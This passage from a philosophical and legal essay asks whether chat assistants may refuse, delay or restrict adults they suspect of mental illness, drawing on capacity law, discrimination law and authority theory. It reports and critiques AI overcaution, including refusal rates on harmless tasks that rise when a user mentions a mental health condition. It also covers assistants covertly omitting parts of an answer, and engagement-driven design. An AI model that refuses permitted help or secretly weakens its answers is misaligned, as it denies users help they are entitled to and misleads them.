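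In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan answered Estlund's question by writing that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test of acceptability came close to a circular defence of democracy. Estlund had never denied that some people are entitled to give orders, and in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) he explained that his question was not rhetorical and could sometimes have a satisfactory answer. Caplan's objection may be a problem for defenders of majority voting, but a Court of Protection judge does not claim authority because more people agree with her. The woman is also deciding mostly about her own money, so "I know best" has to outweigh a stronger claim than a voter's.

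### What a fair procedure adds

Estlund's example of a decision that does have authority is a jury's verdict. A jailer who believes a prisoner is innocent must not free him, and a neighbour who believes an acquitted man is guilty must not punish him. Within limits, the verdict binds them both even if it is wrong. A verdict reached by tossing a coin would bind no one. Testimony, cross-examination and deliberation make a correct verdict more likely, and Estlund thinks this is part of why the verdict has authority. He calls the theory epistemic proceduralism, "epistemic" meaning concerned with knowledge.

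An assistant's judgment lacks the authority that, on this theory, fair procedure gives a court's ruling. The judge's ruling in *SB* bound the hospital although two psychiatrists disagreed with it, and it would have bound the hospital even if they had been right. The assistant's refusal can be defended as a decision made on the woman's behalf only if the assistant is right about her mania.

On this view, empty formalities don't confer authority either. In Pavel Shtukaturov's case in Russia, there was a judge and a psychiatric report, but Shtukaturov didn't know about the hearing, so nobody could test the report against his own account. A company would gain just as little authority by adding an appeal form that nobody reads.

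English law creates a difficulty for this view, because under section 5 of the 2005 Act carers make decisions every day for people with dementia without a judge, a hearing or written reasons. If all these were necessary, most ordinary care would lack authority. A defender can answer that the carer must still take reasonable steps first, and that the person can go to court. Good intentions alone did not satisfy the European Court of Human Rights in *HL*. But the defender then concedes that some safeguards can be absent while the decision is being made, as long as the person can get an outsider to examine it afterwards. A user who receives a vague answer, with no sign that anything is missing, has no safeguards at the time and no way to get the answer examined later.

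### The provider as judge in its own case

A fair process also needs a judge with no stake in the result, and a provider has a stake whenever its model restricts a user. If an assistant writes the woman's plan and she loses her savings, her family may sue the company or go to a newspaper. If it wrongly refuses, she will probably close the app. The company therefore has a reason to treat a doubtful case as illness, regardless of what is best for her.

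Commercial pressure can also work in the opposite direction. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that companies design current assistants to prolong conversations, even when this harms users. Sharma and colleagues found higher ratings for potentially harmful conversations, which gives companies another reason to grant users' requests. The conflict of interest alone doesn't show whether a provider will restrict too many people or too few. The procedural argument doesn't depend on which it is, and the DoLS rule against assessors with a financial interest applies in both cases.

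Erickson proposes that the companies behind these systems should owe users a fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty that a lawyer owes a client, which they do not owe at present. The duty would require companies to disclose conflicts of interest. If a company had taken money from payday lenders, its assistant would have to say so when a user asked about small-business loans. The assistant might also have to tell the woman that it declined partly because its maker feared lawsuits. Erickson thinks a fiduciary assistant could refuse to help with self-harm, but for risks such as vaping it should usually warn people and still give them the information.

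Such a duty would remove some grounds for suspicion, but it would not answer Estlund's question. A loyal financial adviser can tell clients that their plan is foolish, and may perhaps resign, but her loyalty does not give her the right to decide for them.

Clinicians have conflicts too. A psychiatrist may fear blame if a patient she judged capable comes to harm, and Baker warned in *PH* that the wish to protect a patient can distort an assessment. The patient can take the dispute to somebody who does not share the psychiatrist's worry. For chatbots, Dutta Roy (2026) proposes in *We Need Political Philosophy for Mental Health Chatbots* an independent council of clinicians, ethicists and people who have used them. It could delay a product's launch and would oversee audits of cases where the system failed to escalate a crisis. He works on healthcare AI at Kaiser Permanente, an American health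 organisation, but was writing in a personal capacity. His council would mostly supervise rules and products, so the woman would still need somewhere to take her own complaint.

### How much procedure: *Mathews v. Eldridge*

Fair procedure can mean anything from a short conversation to a trial. American courts often decide how much procedure the government owes a person by using the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a US Supreme Court case brought by a man after officials stopped his Social Security disability payments. The Court held that he had no right to a full evidentiary hearing before the payments ended, because due process is "flexible". Under the test, judges weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken decision under existing procedures and the probable value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the expense and administrative burden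 of adding those safeguards.

PastPaperHero's study notes, *Mathews v. Eldridge*, list the protections the Court found sufficient. Officials had to give advance notice, disclose the evidence, accept a written reply and review the decision internally. A full hearing came afterwards, and a claimant who won it received all the missed payments.

The Constitution's due process clauses bind governments, so the woman could not use this test against a private company. The test is still useful for working out what fair treatment would require in her case.

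Her interest is smaller than Eldridge's, since she has lost a draft plan and he lost an income. She could still lose the investment if her partner will not wait beyond this week. She also has an interest in not having a program treat her as ill when she is well.

An assistant that refuses after one message runs a high risk of error, because the message has several innocent explanations. Asking the user who decided to stop the lithium, how long she has planned the business and what she would live on if it failed could change the assistant's conclusion in either direction. She might lie, but a patient being assessed for capacity might too. A human reviewer who saw only the same message would add less, because they would lack the same facts. A call to her husband might add a great deal, but it would reveal her private conversation and so would normally need her permission.

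Of these safeguards, asking questions takes seconds, but human review takes far longer. If a trained person spent ten minutes on each of the 5,000 or so conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, the work would take more than 800 hours, and the company might need to finish it while the users were still waiting.

The test therefore supports telling her the reason for a possible refusal and asking for her answer before refusing, but not holding a hearing before every refusal. Timing matters more for her than it did for Eldridge, because back payments could make up his loss, while a missed deadline cannot be undone. Mistakenly agreeing to help may be just as hard to undo if she transfers the money and loses it. That risk strengthens the case for asking careful questions, but it does not show that the assistant should decide without her answers.

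The *Mathews* test supports less than the procedural view claims. Under the test, procedure matters mainly because it prevents mistakes, so an assistant that almost never made mistakes would owe users almost no procedure. People who think a hearing is also owed as a matter of respect need another argument.

### What people feel when nobody hears them

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tried to separate these two reasons for valuing procedure. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems, eight times each. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, and the researchers independently varied whether rejected applicants could appeal to a human. The right to appeal raised the probability that people chose a system by about 16 percentage points. If people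 wanted it only to correct errors, it should have become more attractive as errors became more common. It did not, and neither did an independent audit for bias or the option to ask for a human from the start.

These results fit the idea that people value procedure partly for its own sake, though the participants may not have worked out how much more useful an appeal becomes when errors are common. Wang and colleagues did not tell them how well the appeal worked. No system in the experiment erred less than 10% of the time, so the results cannot show whether people would still want an appeal if a system were almost always right. Accuracy also mattered a great deal, since cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised the probability that participants chose a system by about 29 points.

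Research on psychiatric admission comes closer to incapacity findings. In the 1990s, researchers in a programme named after the MacArthur Foundation studied how far patients felt coerced when they entered hospital. Lidz, Hoge and colleagues (1995), in *Perceived coercion in mental hospital admission*, interviewed 157 patients at a state hospital in rural Virginia and a community hospital in Pennsylvania within 48 hours of admission. Courts or doctors had committed 42% of them involuntarily. Each patient first described in their own words how they came to be admitted and then answered structured questions.

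Patients felt less coerced when they thought others had respectfully included them in a fair decision, a perception the researchers called procedural justice. Felt coercion was also closely associated with patients' legal status and related to threats and force. But procedural justice was the only factor related to felt coercion at both hospitals and among both voluntary and involuntary patients.

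Later findings are mostly consistent with this. The scoping review *Factors Associated with Perceived Coercion in Adults Receiving Psychiatric Care* reports the same relationship in many quantitative studies, four of which found it specifically among voluntary patients. In one study, patients who had received information and options still felt pressured because they had too little time to decide. Legal status is a poor guide to what individuals feel. *Exploring Patients’ Feeling of Being Coerced During Psychiatric Hospital Admission* cites a 2012 analysis in which about a quarter of legally detained patients did not feel coerced and about a quarter of voluntary patients did. So a person who is formally free to leave, as every chat user is, can still feel pressured.

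These are correlations, and causation could run the other way. Patients who were furious about their admission may have remembered every conversation as unfair, and Lidz and colleagues asked about the admission and the conversations in the same interview, when many patients were still very ill. Staff may also listen more patiently to people who are already willing to stay. Only an experiment that changed how staff treated patients could separate these explanations.

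Even if feeling heard were proven to make patients feel less coerced, that would not show that authority requires fair procedure. A charming doctor could make a patient feel heard while ignoring everything she said, and she would feel less coerced without having had a fair process. The research supports the narrower conclusion that when a decision goes against people, they often care about how it was made as well as what they lost.

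The same problem appears more sharply in studies of chat assistants. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 Americans rate 3,840 responses to requests that could be innocent or harmful. Participants disliked flat refusals most. They rated refusals that gave reasons more highly, particularly on transparency, but the refusals they liked best were vague answers that looked cooperative and did not say that anything had been left out. These cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals.

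A company that followed these ratings would hide its refusals, and a user cannot contest a judgment that she does not know about. This is a good reason not to measure fair procedure by satisfaction. The participants were also role-playing and rated each reply right after seeing it, so they never had to deal with the consequences of an incomplete plan.

Explaining a refusal helps less than one might expect. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions with answers that were correct, false or missing. When an assistant refused two of the 18, a short explanation raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four, the improvement was not statistically significant. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less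 accurate than the correct ones. The explanations were that the assistant lacked information or had found conflicting information, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to being told that an assistant had doubts about their state of mind, which might be much more hurtful.

People who have sought mental health support from chatbots describe experiences closer to the woman's. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) collects users' complaints that abrupt safety refusals feel "arbitrary" and like a rejection. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 such users, 13 of whom had received refusals themselves, and 21 mental health professionals. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, the professionals rated example refusals 4.07 on average and the users 3.64. The gap is small, and the researchers took the examples from news stories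 and Reddit posts, which tend to report bad experiences. Tang and colleagues also note that AI companies usually design refusals with little input from clinicians or the people who receive them.

### Raz's test of authority

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that authority exists to serve the people under it. Normally, one person has authority over another if the other would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following the first person's directions than by relying on her own judgment. A walker lost in fog who does better by obeying a mountain guide than by trusting her own sense of direction has reason to treat the guide's instructions as binding, even though the guide held no hearing before giving them.

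An assistant might pass this test on a narrow matter. Suppose it tells the woman to wait until she has slept and spoken to her psychiatrist. Waiting does her little harm if the plan is sound and the partner is patient, and it may help her a great deal if she is becoming manic, because mania can raise confidence while damaging judgment. If people in her position would do better by following this advice than by relying on themselves, the assistant could have some authority over the timing of the transfer under Raz's test, with no presumption, hearing or independent judge. This is a serious challenge to the claim that authority always requires fair procedure.

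The assistant would still have to do more than be right once to pass the test. She would have to do better with its help than she would otherwise, and she may have a husband and a doctor to consult. Raz also held that directions should rest on the reasons that apply to the person who receives them. Those reasons include her savings and her business partner, but not the company's wish to avoid a lawsuit. The conflict of interest therefore counts against the assistant on Raz's account as well.

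Another difficulty is that a woman who cannot judge the business may be no better at judging which assistant to trust. Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that an expert's authority can be justified only as a way of making up for the other person's unreliability or similar shortcomings. The justification fails if deciding to obey exposes that person to problems very like the ones the expert was supposed to solve. If illness makes her dismiss every warning, she will dismiss the assistant's too, and may switch to a more flattering one. A court or an outside assessor can check an expert for people in this position, which is one reason Raz's account may need procedure in practice, though not in principle.

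In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Peter reports the philosopher Stephen Darwall's objection that Raz does not clearly separate expertise from authority. Suppose an investment adviser would manage the woman's savings better than she does. She may be foolish to ignore him, but it is hard to see how she wrongs him or breaks any obligation by doing so. If Darwall is right, Raz has shown when someone has good reason to take advice, but has not answered Estlund's question about what makes the adviser boss.

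Raz later added an independence condition, which answers part of the objection. Even if following someone else would lead to better choices, that person has authority only on matters where choosing well is more important than choosing for oneself. It is not more important in marriage, where few people would accept a spouse chosen by a better judge of character, or in choosing what work to do. Putting one's savings into a business with a partner is close to these choices. If the woman can weigh the risk, an assistant would have no authority to decide for her, even if it predicted business failures far better than she could.

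If illness prevents her from weighing it, her choice reflects less of her own judgment and there is less independence to protect. Applying the condition therefore requires knowing whether she has capacity. At 3 a.m., the assistant's best way to find out is to ask her what she thinks would happen if she lost the money, and to take her answer seriously.

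## The view that declining to help claims no authority

Suppose the assistant asks the woman what would happen if she lost the money, gets a vague answer and declines to write the plan. People who hold this view say that the assistant needs no right to decide for her, because it has decided nothing. Her savings are still in her account, and she can still move them.

An incapacity finding changes what she can legally do. If the Court of Protection found that she could not manage her money and appointed her husband to do it, the bank would have to follow his instructions instead of hers. An assistant's refusal leaves her legal powers as they were. It also does not fit Estlund's definition of authority, since an assistant that says "I won't write this" neither requires her to do anything nor forbids her from doing anything.

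People decline to help one another all the time without a hearing. A publisher rejects a manuscript, and an accountant turns away a client whose scheme looks reckless. Some refusals depend on the customer's state. Bar staff in England commit an offence if they knowingly sell alcohol to someone who is drunk, so they judge customers by their speech and balance. They decide within seconds and the customer has no right of appeal, but nobody thinks they have taken charge of the customer's life.

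In *Burke* (2005), the Court of Appeal held that a patient cannot oblige a doctor to give a treatment that the doctor thinks is against the patient's clinical needs. The doctor can refuse without first finding that the patient lacks capacity, and an assistant that declines to write a business plan needs no such finding either. The judges did expect the doctor to discuss the treatment and offer to arrange a second opinion, so a doctor who declines still has duties to the patient.

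Terms of service support this view better than they support the claim that users have consented to an assessment of their state of mind. Defenders of the view need only show that the company never promised to write every plan, not that the woman accepted anyone's authority, and standard terms usually let a company limit its service. If she could demand a hearing before every refusal, she would have a claim on the assistant's work that authors do not have on a publisher's.

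### Refusals the user cannot see

This argument assumes that the woman knows about the refusal. A drunk customer whom the barman refuses to serve can go home or try another pub. If the barman quietly waters down his whisky instead, the customer pays for something he did not get and has no reason to leave.

An assistant does something similar if it infers mania, writes a plan without the section on raising the money quickly, and presents the plan as complete. The woman may take it to her business partner and decide using a document the assistant deliberately weakened. Nobody has ordered her to do anything, but the assistant has influenced her choice without her knowledge, which an open refusal would not do. A company might defend this by arguing that a blunt refusal could upset someone in a crisis. That may be a good reason in some cases, but it is an argument about her welfare, so the company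 can no longer say that it simply left her free to choose.

Switching her to a more cautious model without telling her raises a milder form of the same problem, since she can at least ask which model is answering.

### Alerts, police reports and closed accounts

Some measures go further than withholding help. An alert to a relative reveals something about the user, and a report to the police may bring officers to her home. She cannot undo either by switching to another app.

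Reporting a user to the police does not by itself claim authority over her. A shopkeeper can call the police about a customer, and the officers then decide what to do under their own legal powers. But calling the police goes further than declining a sale, and the shopkeeper has to justify it by the danger. A company that reports a user needs the same kind of justification. Alerting a contact she chose in advance is justified mainly by her consent.

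Closing an account comes closer to declining, since a pub can ban a customer. But if the woman has kept drafts and months of notes in her account, closing it may take away things she already had, which a pub ban does not do. A company could reduce this difference by letting her download them first.

### Whether users can go elsewhere

An open refusal leaves the woman's choice intact only if she has a realistic alternative, and the evidence on this is thin. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that restriction tends to send people elsewhere instead of protecting them. They say that users who are denied emotional conversation on one platform go to role-play communities or to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the platform's controls. This is plausible, but they give no figures on how many people switch.

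A person whom one model turns away may well get help from another, and differences in refusal rates between models support this indirectly. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested models on AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks that require several steps and software tools, and on harmless versions of the same tasks. With no information about the user, Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the harmless tasks, DeepSeek 3.2 refused 0.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8%. The harmless tasks resemble malicious ones, however, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the models refuse ordinary requests, and newer models have replaced some of those tested.

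The comparison with a shop is weaker because a chat assistant serves far more people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. A shopkeeper's prejudice affects the customers of one shop, but a model that responds badly to the word "lithium" may do so with everyone who mentions it. If several companies train their models to respond the same way, users will not avoid the problem by switching to another assistant.

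Reliance also matters. Someone who has used an assistant for a year may have stored her files in it and may no longer know who else to ask. Tang and colleagues, who also interviewed 16 people, describe a refusal as a process that runs from what the user expected to what she does afterwards. The ChatGPT subscribers who protested when OpenAI switched their models evidently did not see one model as a replacement for another, although their complaints do not show how many people felt the same way.

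Professionals owe more to people who depend on them. An English solicitor is free to turn down a new client, but can drop an existing one only for good reason and with reasonable notice. Erickson argues that a company takes on similar duties when it designs an assistant to behave like a trusted adviser, and so cannot excuse itself by calling the assistant a tool like a hammer. The solicitor's duty suggests a reasonable compromise, because it still allows advisers to decline. If the assistant has worked on the woman's plan for two months and stops three days before her deadline, the company owes her a clear warning and her drafts, but not necessarily the rest of the plan.

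### Refusing a service because of a perceived disability

The shopkeeper's freedom to turn customers away also has legal limits. The *Draft Code of Practice for services, public functions and associations* (2026), from Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), gives the example of a cashier who worries that paracetamol may be risky in pregnancy and refuses to sell it to a pregnant woman. The refusal is likely to be unlawful discrimination, although the cashier means well and the customer could buy the tablets next door. The EHRC issued this text as the final Code, which came into force on 5 August, according to Business Wales' *Services Code of Practice comes into force* (2026). Courts must consider the Code where it is relevant, but it does not make law.

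The underlying statute, the *Equality Act 2010*, forbids anyone who provides a service to the public to discriminate by refusing it, offering it on worse terms or ending it. This applies to free services and, as the EHRC explains, to services on websites. Under section 31, giving someone a service of lower quality than the public usually gets also counts as not providing it, so a secretly weakened plan could be as unlawful as an open refusal. A company could not rely on its terms of service either, because a contract term that provides for unlawful discrimination is unenforceable.

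Disability is one of the characteristics the Act protects. It means a physical or mental impairment with a substantial and long-term effect (usually at least 12 months) on ordinary activities. The relevant effect is the one the impairment would have without treatment, so a person whose bipolar disorder is well controlled by lithium may still be disabled in law. Someone who is distraught for a week after a divorce is not, so the Act does not cover every judgment that a user is vulnerable.

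One of the two main claims the woman could make is direct discrimination under section 13 of the *Equality Act 2010*. She would have to show that the assistant treated her less favourably because of a disability. The disability need not be the only reason, but it must have had a significant influence. The company could not defend the refusal as proportionate, since Parliament allows that defence only for age discrimination.

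She might not need to be disabled to make this claim. In *Chief Constable of Norfolk v Coffey* (2019), a police officer with some hearing loss applied for a job with the Norfolk force. The officer was not disabled, and medical advice indicated that she would pass a practical test, but an acting chief inspector rejected her for not meeting the hearing standard. The Court of Appeal upheld her claim of discrimination because of a perceived disability. According to BDBF's *Direct discrimination due to perceived disability of police officer*, the decision-maker must believe that every element of the legal definition is present, but need not think of it as a "disability".

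This test is hard to apply to an assistant. If an assistant infers from the word "lithium" that the woman has bipolar disorder, that inference may meet the definition, but an inference that she seems agitated tonight would not. It is also unclear what it means for a program to believe anything, and possibly no employee read her message. A court might look instead at the company's instructions to the model, or at whether the answer changes when the user doesn't mention lithium.

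Yildirim ran a similar test, giving models each task with no description of the user, with a short description of the user's ordinary job and hobbies, and with that description plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of harmless tasks in the first version, 38.1% in the second and 46.0% in the third. Refusals rose less in other models, and many of the differences made by the added sentence were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Mentioning a job and hobbies alone raised refusals, so a model may become more cautious for reasons unrelated to mental illness. In a smaller test, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect. Yildirim does not claim to have shown stigma, but the results make it reasonable to ask companies for tests of this kind.

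The woman would also have to compare herself with someone in similar circumstances without the condition. This could be a man who also hasn't slept, wants to move his savings this week and never mentions lithium. If the assistant would refuse him too, it is probably refusing because of the lost sleep and the hurry, and her claim of direct discrimination fails.

Her other claim would then be stronger. Section 15 protects a disabled person from unfavourable treatment because of something arising from the disability, such as sleeplessness during a manic episode, and requires no comparison. But the company can defend itself by showing that it did not know, and could not reasonably have known, of the disability, or that the refusal was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Protecting her savings would probably be a legitimate aim, so the dispute would be about whether a warning or a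 few questions would have been enough.

According to Lewis Silkin's *Discrimination because of a perceived disability is unlawful confirms Court of Appeal*, the wording of section 15 does not seem to cover people who are only thought to be disabled, and the judges in *Coffey* left the point open. A user whom an assistant wrongly judges to be ill may therefore have only a claim for direct discrimination. A foreign provider could also dispute whether the Act applies to it, because the Act generally covers conduct in Great Britain and has separate territorial rules for online services.

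In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act (1990) protects people who have a disability, have a record of one, or are regarded as having one. Since Congress amended the Act in 2008, a claimant under the "regarded as" limb need only show that someone treated her in a prohibited way because of an actual or perceived impairment. She does not have to prove that anyone thought it limited her life. The limb excludes impairments that are both minor and expected to last six months or less. An inference that she has bipolar disorder would meet this test more easily than the inference in *Coffey*.

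She would have difficulty showing that the Act applies to the assistant. Its rules for private businesses cover "places of public accommodation", such as shops, banks and lawyers' offices, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether these include businesses without premises. The appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, requires a connection to a physical place. A claim there about a stand-alone assistant would probably fail, but a claim against a bank whose assistant serves its branch customers would have a better chance.

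No British or American court or regulator appears to have decided whether an assistant may refuse an adult because of a perceived mental illness. The EHRC wrote its guidance on artificial intelligence, described in its *Addressing the equality and human rights impact of digital services*, for public bodies, though it suggests that private organisations can use the principles. In 2022 the EHRC was supporting a driver's race discrimination claim over Uber's use of facial recognition to check identity, which shows that it will challenge private companies' automated decisions. That claim did not concern disability or a refusal to answer.

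### What the view covers

The view is convincing when an assistant openly declines a particular task and the user can easily get the help elsewhere. The 3 a.m. refusal probably qualifies. Teen settings partly qualify, because an adult placed in them is notified and can use another service, but they change her whole account and not just one answer. The view does not cover hidden softening or unannounced switches, because the user does not know to look elsewhere. It also does not cover police reports or alerts, which bring other people into her life, or a closed account or sudden withdrawal of help when she loses her work or has come to depend on the service.

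The cashier in the EHRC's example claimed no authority over the pregnant customer and probably still broke the law. A company that shows it never claimed to decide for the woman has answered one complaint, but it may still have to explain why she got less help than another adult would have. Its position would be stronger if the assistant had told her plainly that it would not write the plan that night and that she could ask someone else.

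## The view that light restrictions need only light safeguards

A company may owe the woman an explanation but not a hearing. Most people who judge another adult's capacity never hold a hearing. According to the *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice*, people do millions of things every day to or for adults who cannot decide about their own care or consent to it. A care worker considers whether a man with dementia can agree to a bath, and later a district nurse considers whether he can agree to a new dressing. Each usually makes the judgment on the spot, with no form, second opinion or judge.

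Only a small share of judgments about capacity involve expert reports and court hearings, which weakens the contrast between the law and chat assistants. It may be unfair to compare an assistant that refuses one request with the Court of Protection. A care worker who makes everyday judgments about capacity is a closer comparison. People who take this view want the safeguards to match the weight of the restriction.

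### What carers can decide without paperwork

*What is the Mental Capacity Act 2005?*, a guide from the NHS trust Gloucestershire Hospitals, supports a sliding scale by telling staff to assess capacity more rigorously and keep fuller records for more serious decisions.

Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Capacity for Care Providers*, distinguish considering capacity from formally recording a conclusion about it. Good care staff consider it all the time by noticing whether someone is struggling with a choice. They need a formal record only if the person faces a specific decision, there is a reasonable basis for doubting that they can make it, and the decision is significant enough to justify the paperwork. Choosing breakfast or a television programme normally doesn't require one, even for someone with a serious cognitive impairment. Staff also have nothing to assess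 if nobody is making a decision yet, for example when a care home has fitted an alarm to a resident's door but has no plans to use it.

A routine choice can become significant because of who is making it. An ordinary takeaway needs no record, but one that will aggravate a serious health condition may. Ruck Keene and colleagues also tell care homes to resist inspectors who want a formal assessment for every part of a care plan, because the extra forms take staff away from residents and can obscure the cases that need attention. Requiring a provider to document every cautious reply from its assistant could cause the same problems.

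However, the law does not always match light procedure with light restrictions. Under the Code, section 5 can protect carers who move someone into a care home against the person's objections, although the carers must consider the move with particular care and a serious dispute can go to court. So the use of informal judgments in everyday care doesn't mean they are always about small things.

### Restraint and emergencies

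Section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* defines restraint as using or threatening force against someone who resists, or restricting someone's movement whether or not they resist. A carer who restrains someone has section 5's protection only if the carer reasonably believes that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and only if the restraint is proportionate to both the likelihood and the seriousness of that harm.

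In one of the Code's examples, a carer may hold the arm of a person who does not understand traffic while he crosses the road, but may not keep him indoors permanently. Restraint for convenience is never justified, but restraint to prevent an uncertain harm sometimes is. In one of the Code's invented cases, a doctor has staff restrain a man for a blood test because he may have a hormone imbalance, although the result might be normal. The Code also lists heavy spending during a manic phase as a kind of harm, so the risk to the woman's savings would count.

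Section 6 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 limits what carers may do to people whom they already reasonably believe to lack capacity. It does not permit even small restraints on anyone else, so it gives a carer no right to hold the arm of a capable adult who crosses the road carelessly. A chat assistant's refusal is not restraint in this sense, since it uses no force and stops nobody from moving. Anyone who applies the section's proportionality test to assistants still has to explain why an assistant may restrict a user before it has good grounds to think that she can't decide.

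Urgency reduces how much a carer has to find out before acting. In another of the Code's cases, a mugger stabs Mrs Prior and leaves her unconscious with no identification. A doctor gives her a blood transfusion to save her life. Her relatives later explain that she would have refused it because of her beliefs. Section 5 protects the doctor because he had no way of knowing this, but he can now take her beliefs into account in any later treatment. If hospital staff are satisfied that a patient has made a valid advance refusal covering the treatment, they must follow it even in an emergency.

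When a user writes that they have just taken an overdose, an assistant has a similar reason to give the emergency number before asking questions. The woman with the savings plan has until the end of the week, so the assistant has time to ask questions first.

### Mill's bridge and Feinberg's pause

The philosophical case for brief interference often starts with a passage in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge that an onlooker knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought the onlooker could seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river".

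Mill immediately added that if the bridge is only risky, the man alone can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough, so other people may warn him but not stop him. He made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to think properly.

The main example, the unsafe bridge, does little to justify a chat assistant's refusal, because the assistant can always put a warning in its reply. The assistant also does not know that the woman's business is unsafe, as the bridge is. A defender of the refusal would have to rely on the exception for excitement, which depends on whether she is manic, and the assistant does not know that either.

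The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in his essay *Legal Paternalism* (1971), and later in *Harm to Self* (1986), that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their choice is substantially involuntary, or when a temporary intervention is necessary to find out whether it is voluntary. This position is called soft paternalism. Its second condition can justify a pause without proof of incapacity, because the purpose of the pause is to find out.

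Feinberg illustrates this with a patient who asks for a drug that his doctor says will harm him. If the patient replies that the drug is harmless, he is mistaken about a medical fact and has not chosen the harm. If he replies that he wants the harm, the doctor has reason to suspect that something is wrong and to look into it. If he replies that the pleasure is worth the risk, and he is calm and well informed, Feinberg's principle leaves the choice to him. The request is the same in each case, so the doctor can distinguish them only by the patient's answer. Similarly, the woman might answer that there is no chance of losing the money, or that she could lose all of it and has decided to take the risk.

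Feinberg also thought that some plans are strange or damaging enough to raise a presumption that the person has not chosen them voluntarily. This is in tension with the 2005 Act's protection of unwise choices. The two can be reconciled if a plan's strangeness justifies only asking the person about it, since asking does not treat them as incapable.

Feinberg's argument covers only temporary interference that yields information. It does not support an assistant that declines the plan, suggests a doctor and ends the subject, because that assistant has learned nothing about whether the woman's choice is voluntary.

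Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Protecting autonomy* (2026) describes a High Court case involving something close to the pause he had in mind. Devon and Cornwall Police telephoned a judge out of hours to stop a woman, X, taking a flight that evening. She had escaped from an abusive husband abroad, and the police feared he would kill her if she went back. They accepted that she had capacity, but believed that threats and family pressure had overpowered her will. They asked for short travel restrictions to give her "some breathing space".

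Mr Justice Hayden granted the restrictions without hearing from X. At a second hearing, where she had a lawyer, he found that she had begun to recover her autonomy. He relied on a detective's statement that she was working well with the police and support agencies and that she now accepted the journey would probably have killed her. This evidence is encouraging, but it came from the people who had asked for the order.

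The procedure matched the urgency, with a telephone call first and a fuller hearing later. But the police needed a judge even for a short delay. They could also compare what X was now telling them with the detailed accounts of abuse she had given earlier and never withdrawn. The assistant has nothing comparable for the woman with the savings plan.

### A ladder for chat assistants

No statute or official guidance appears to grade the restrictions a chat assistant can impose. The ladder below is an original proposal with no legal force. It takes the idea of proportionality from section 6 and the idea of a temporary pause from Feinberg, and lists the minimum safeguards each step should have.

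| Step | Duration | Reversibility | Visibility | Third parties | Minimum safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | One message | The user can ignore it | Full | None | The question concerns the decision, and she can decline to answer |
| Add context, such as a warning | One reply | The user can ignore it | Full | None | The full answer comes with it |
| Delay | Minutes to a day | Good, unless a deadline passes | Only if the assistant explains | None | A reason, an end time, and a use for the pause |
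| Withhold all or part of an answer | Until she gets help elsewhere | Depends on her alternatives | Only if the assistant explains | None | A question first, then a plain statement of what is missing and why |
| Change the account | Until somebody changes it back | Depends on the provider | Only with notice | Possibly outside checkers | Notice, a reason, an expiry date, and a person who can reverse it |
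| Contact a third party | One message, with lasting effects | None | Only with notice | Yes | A human decision, a record, and either advance consent or imminent serious danger |

One step can amount to another. A question that the user must answer before getting any help is also a delay. If the woman's deadline is Friday, a delay until the morning does her little harm, but a delay until Saturday is a refusal. A delay also needs a purpose, such as letting her answer a question or seeing whether she still wants the plan after some sleep.

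Whether a person can see a restriction matters more than how long it lasts, because every other safeguard depends on the person knowing about it. An undisclosed omission in a single answer therefore fails to meet even a graduated standard of safeguards, however small the omission is. The assistant would have to disclose the omission or supply the missing information.

At the lower steps, the assistant might ask the woman two questions at 3 a.m. and give her a warning. If she explained what she would live on and why her partner needed the money now, the assistant would write the plan. If she said the business could not fail because she had been chosen to succeed, the assistant could write the market analysis that night and hold back the instructions for moving the money until morning. It would tell her about the delay. This applies the 2005 Act's preference for less restrictive options.

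A weakness of the ladder is that the same restriction burdens a user who depends on the assistant more than one who has an accountant. An assistant should move a restriction up a step when the user has told it about a deadline or their reliance on its help, but it often won't know about either.

### What stands behind the care worker

The comparison with the care worker leaves out what happens if she is wrong. She is identifiable and has an employer, and the man's daughter can ask her why she thought he could not agree to the bath. She has to be able to describe the steps she took to reach that view. If the family still disagree, they can take the dispute as far as the Court of Protection. Section 5 gives her only a defence, not a general power to decide for him.

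The defence has limits when people disagree. According to a legal text from the Legal Action Group, while a significant disagreement about the person's best interests remains unresolved, a carer cannot reasonably believe that it is in those interests to put off going to court and carry on under section 5. The law lets the care worker act informally partly because a formal process takes over when somebody seriously objects. On this argument, light safeguards work only where heavy ones are also available, and an assistant that copies the care worker's informality leaves out the formal process.

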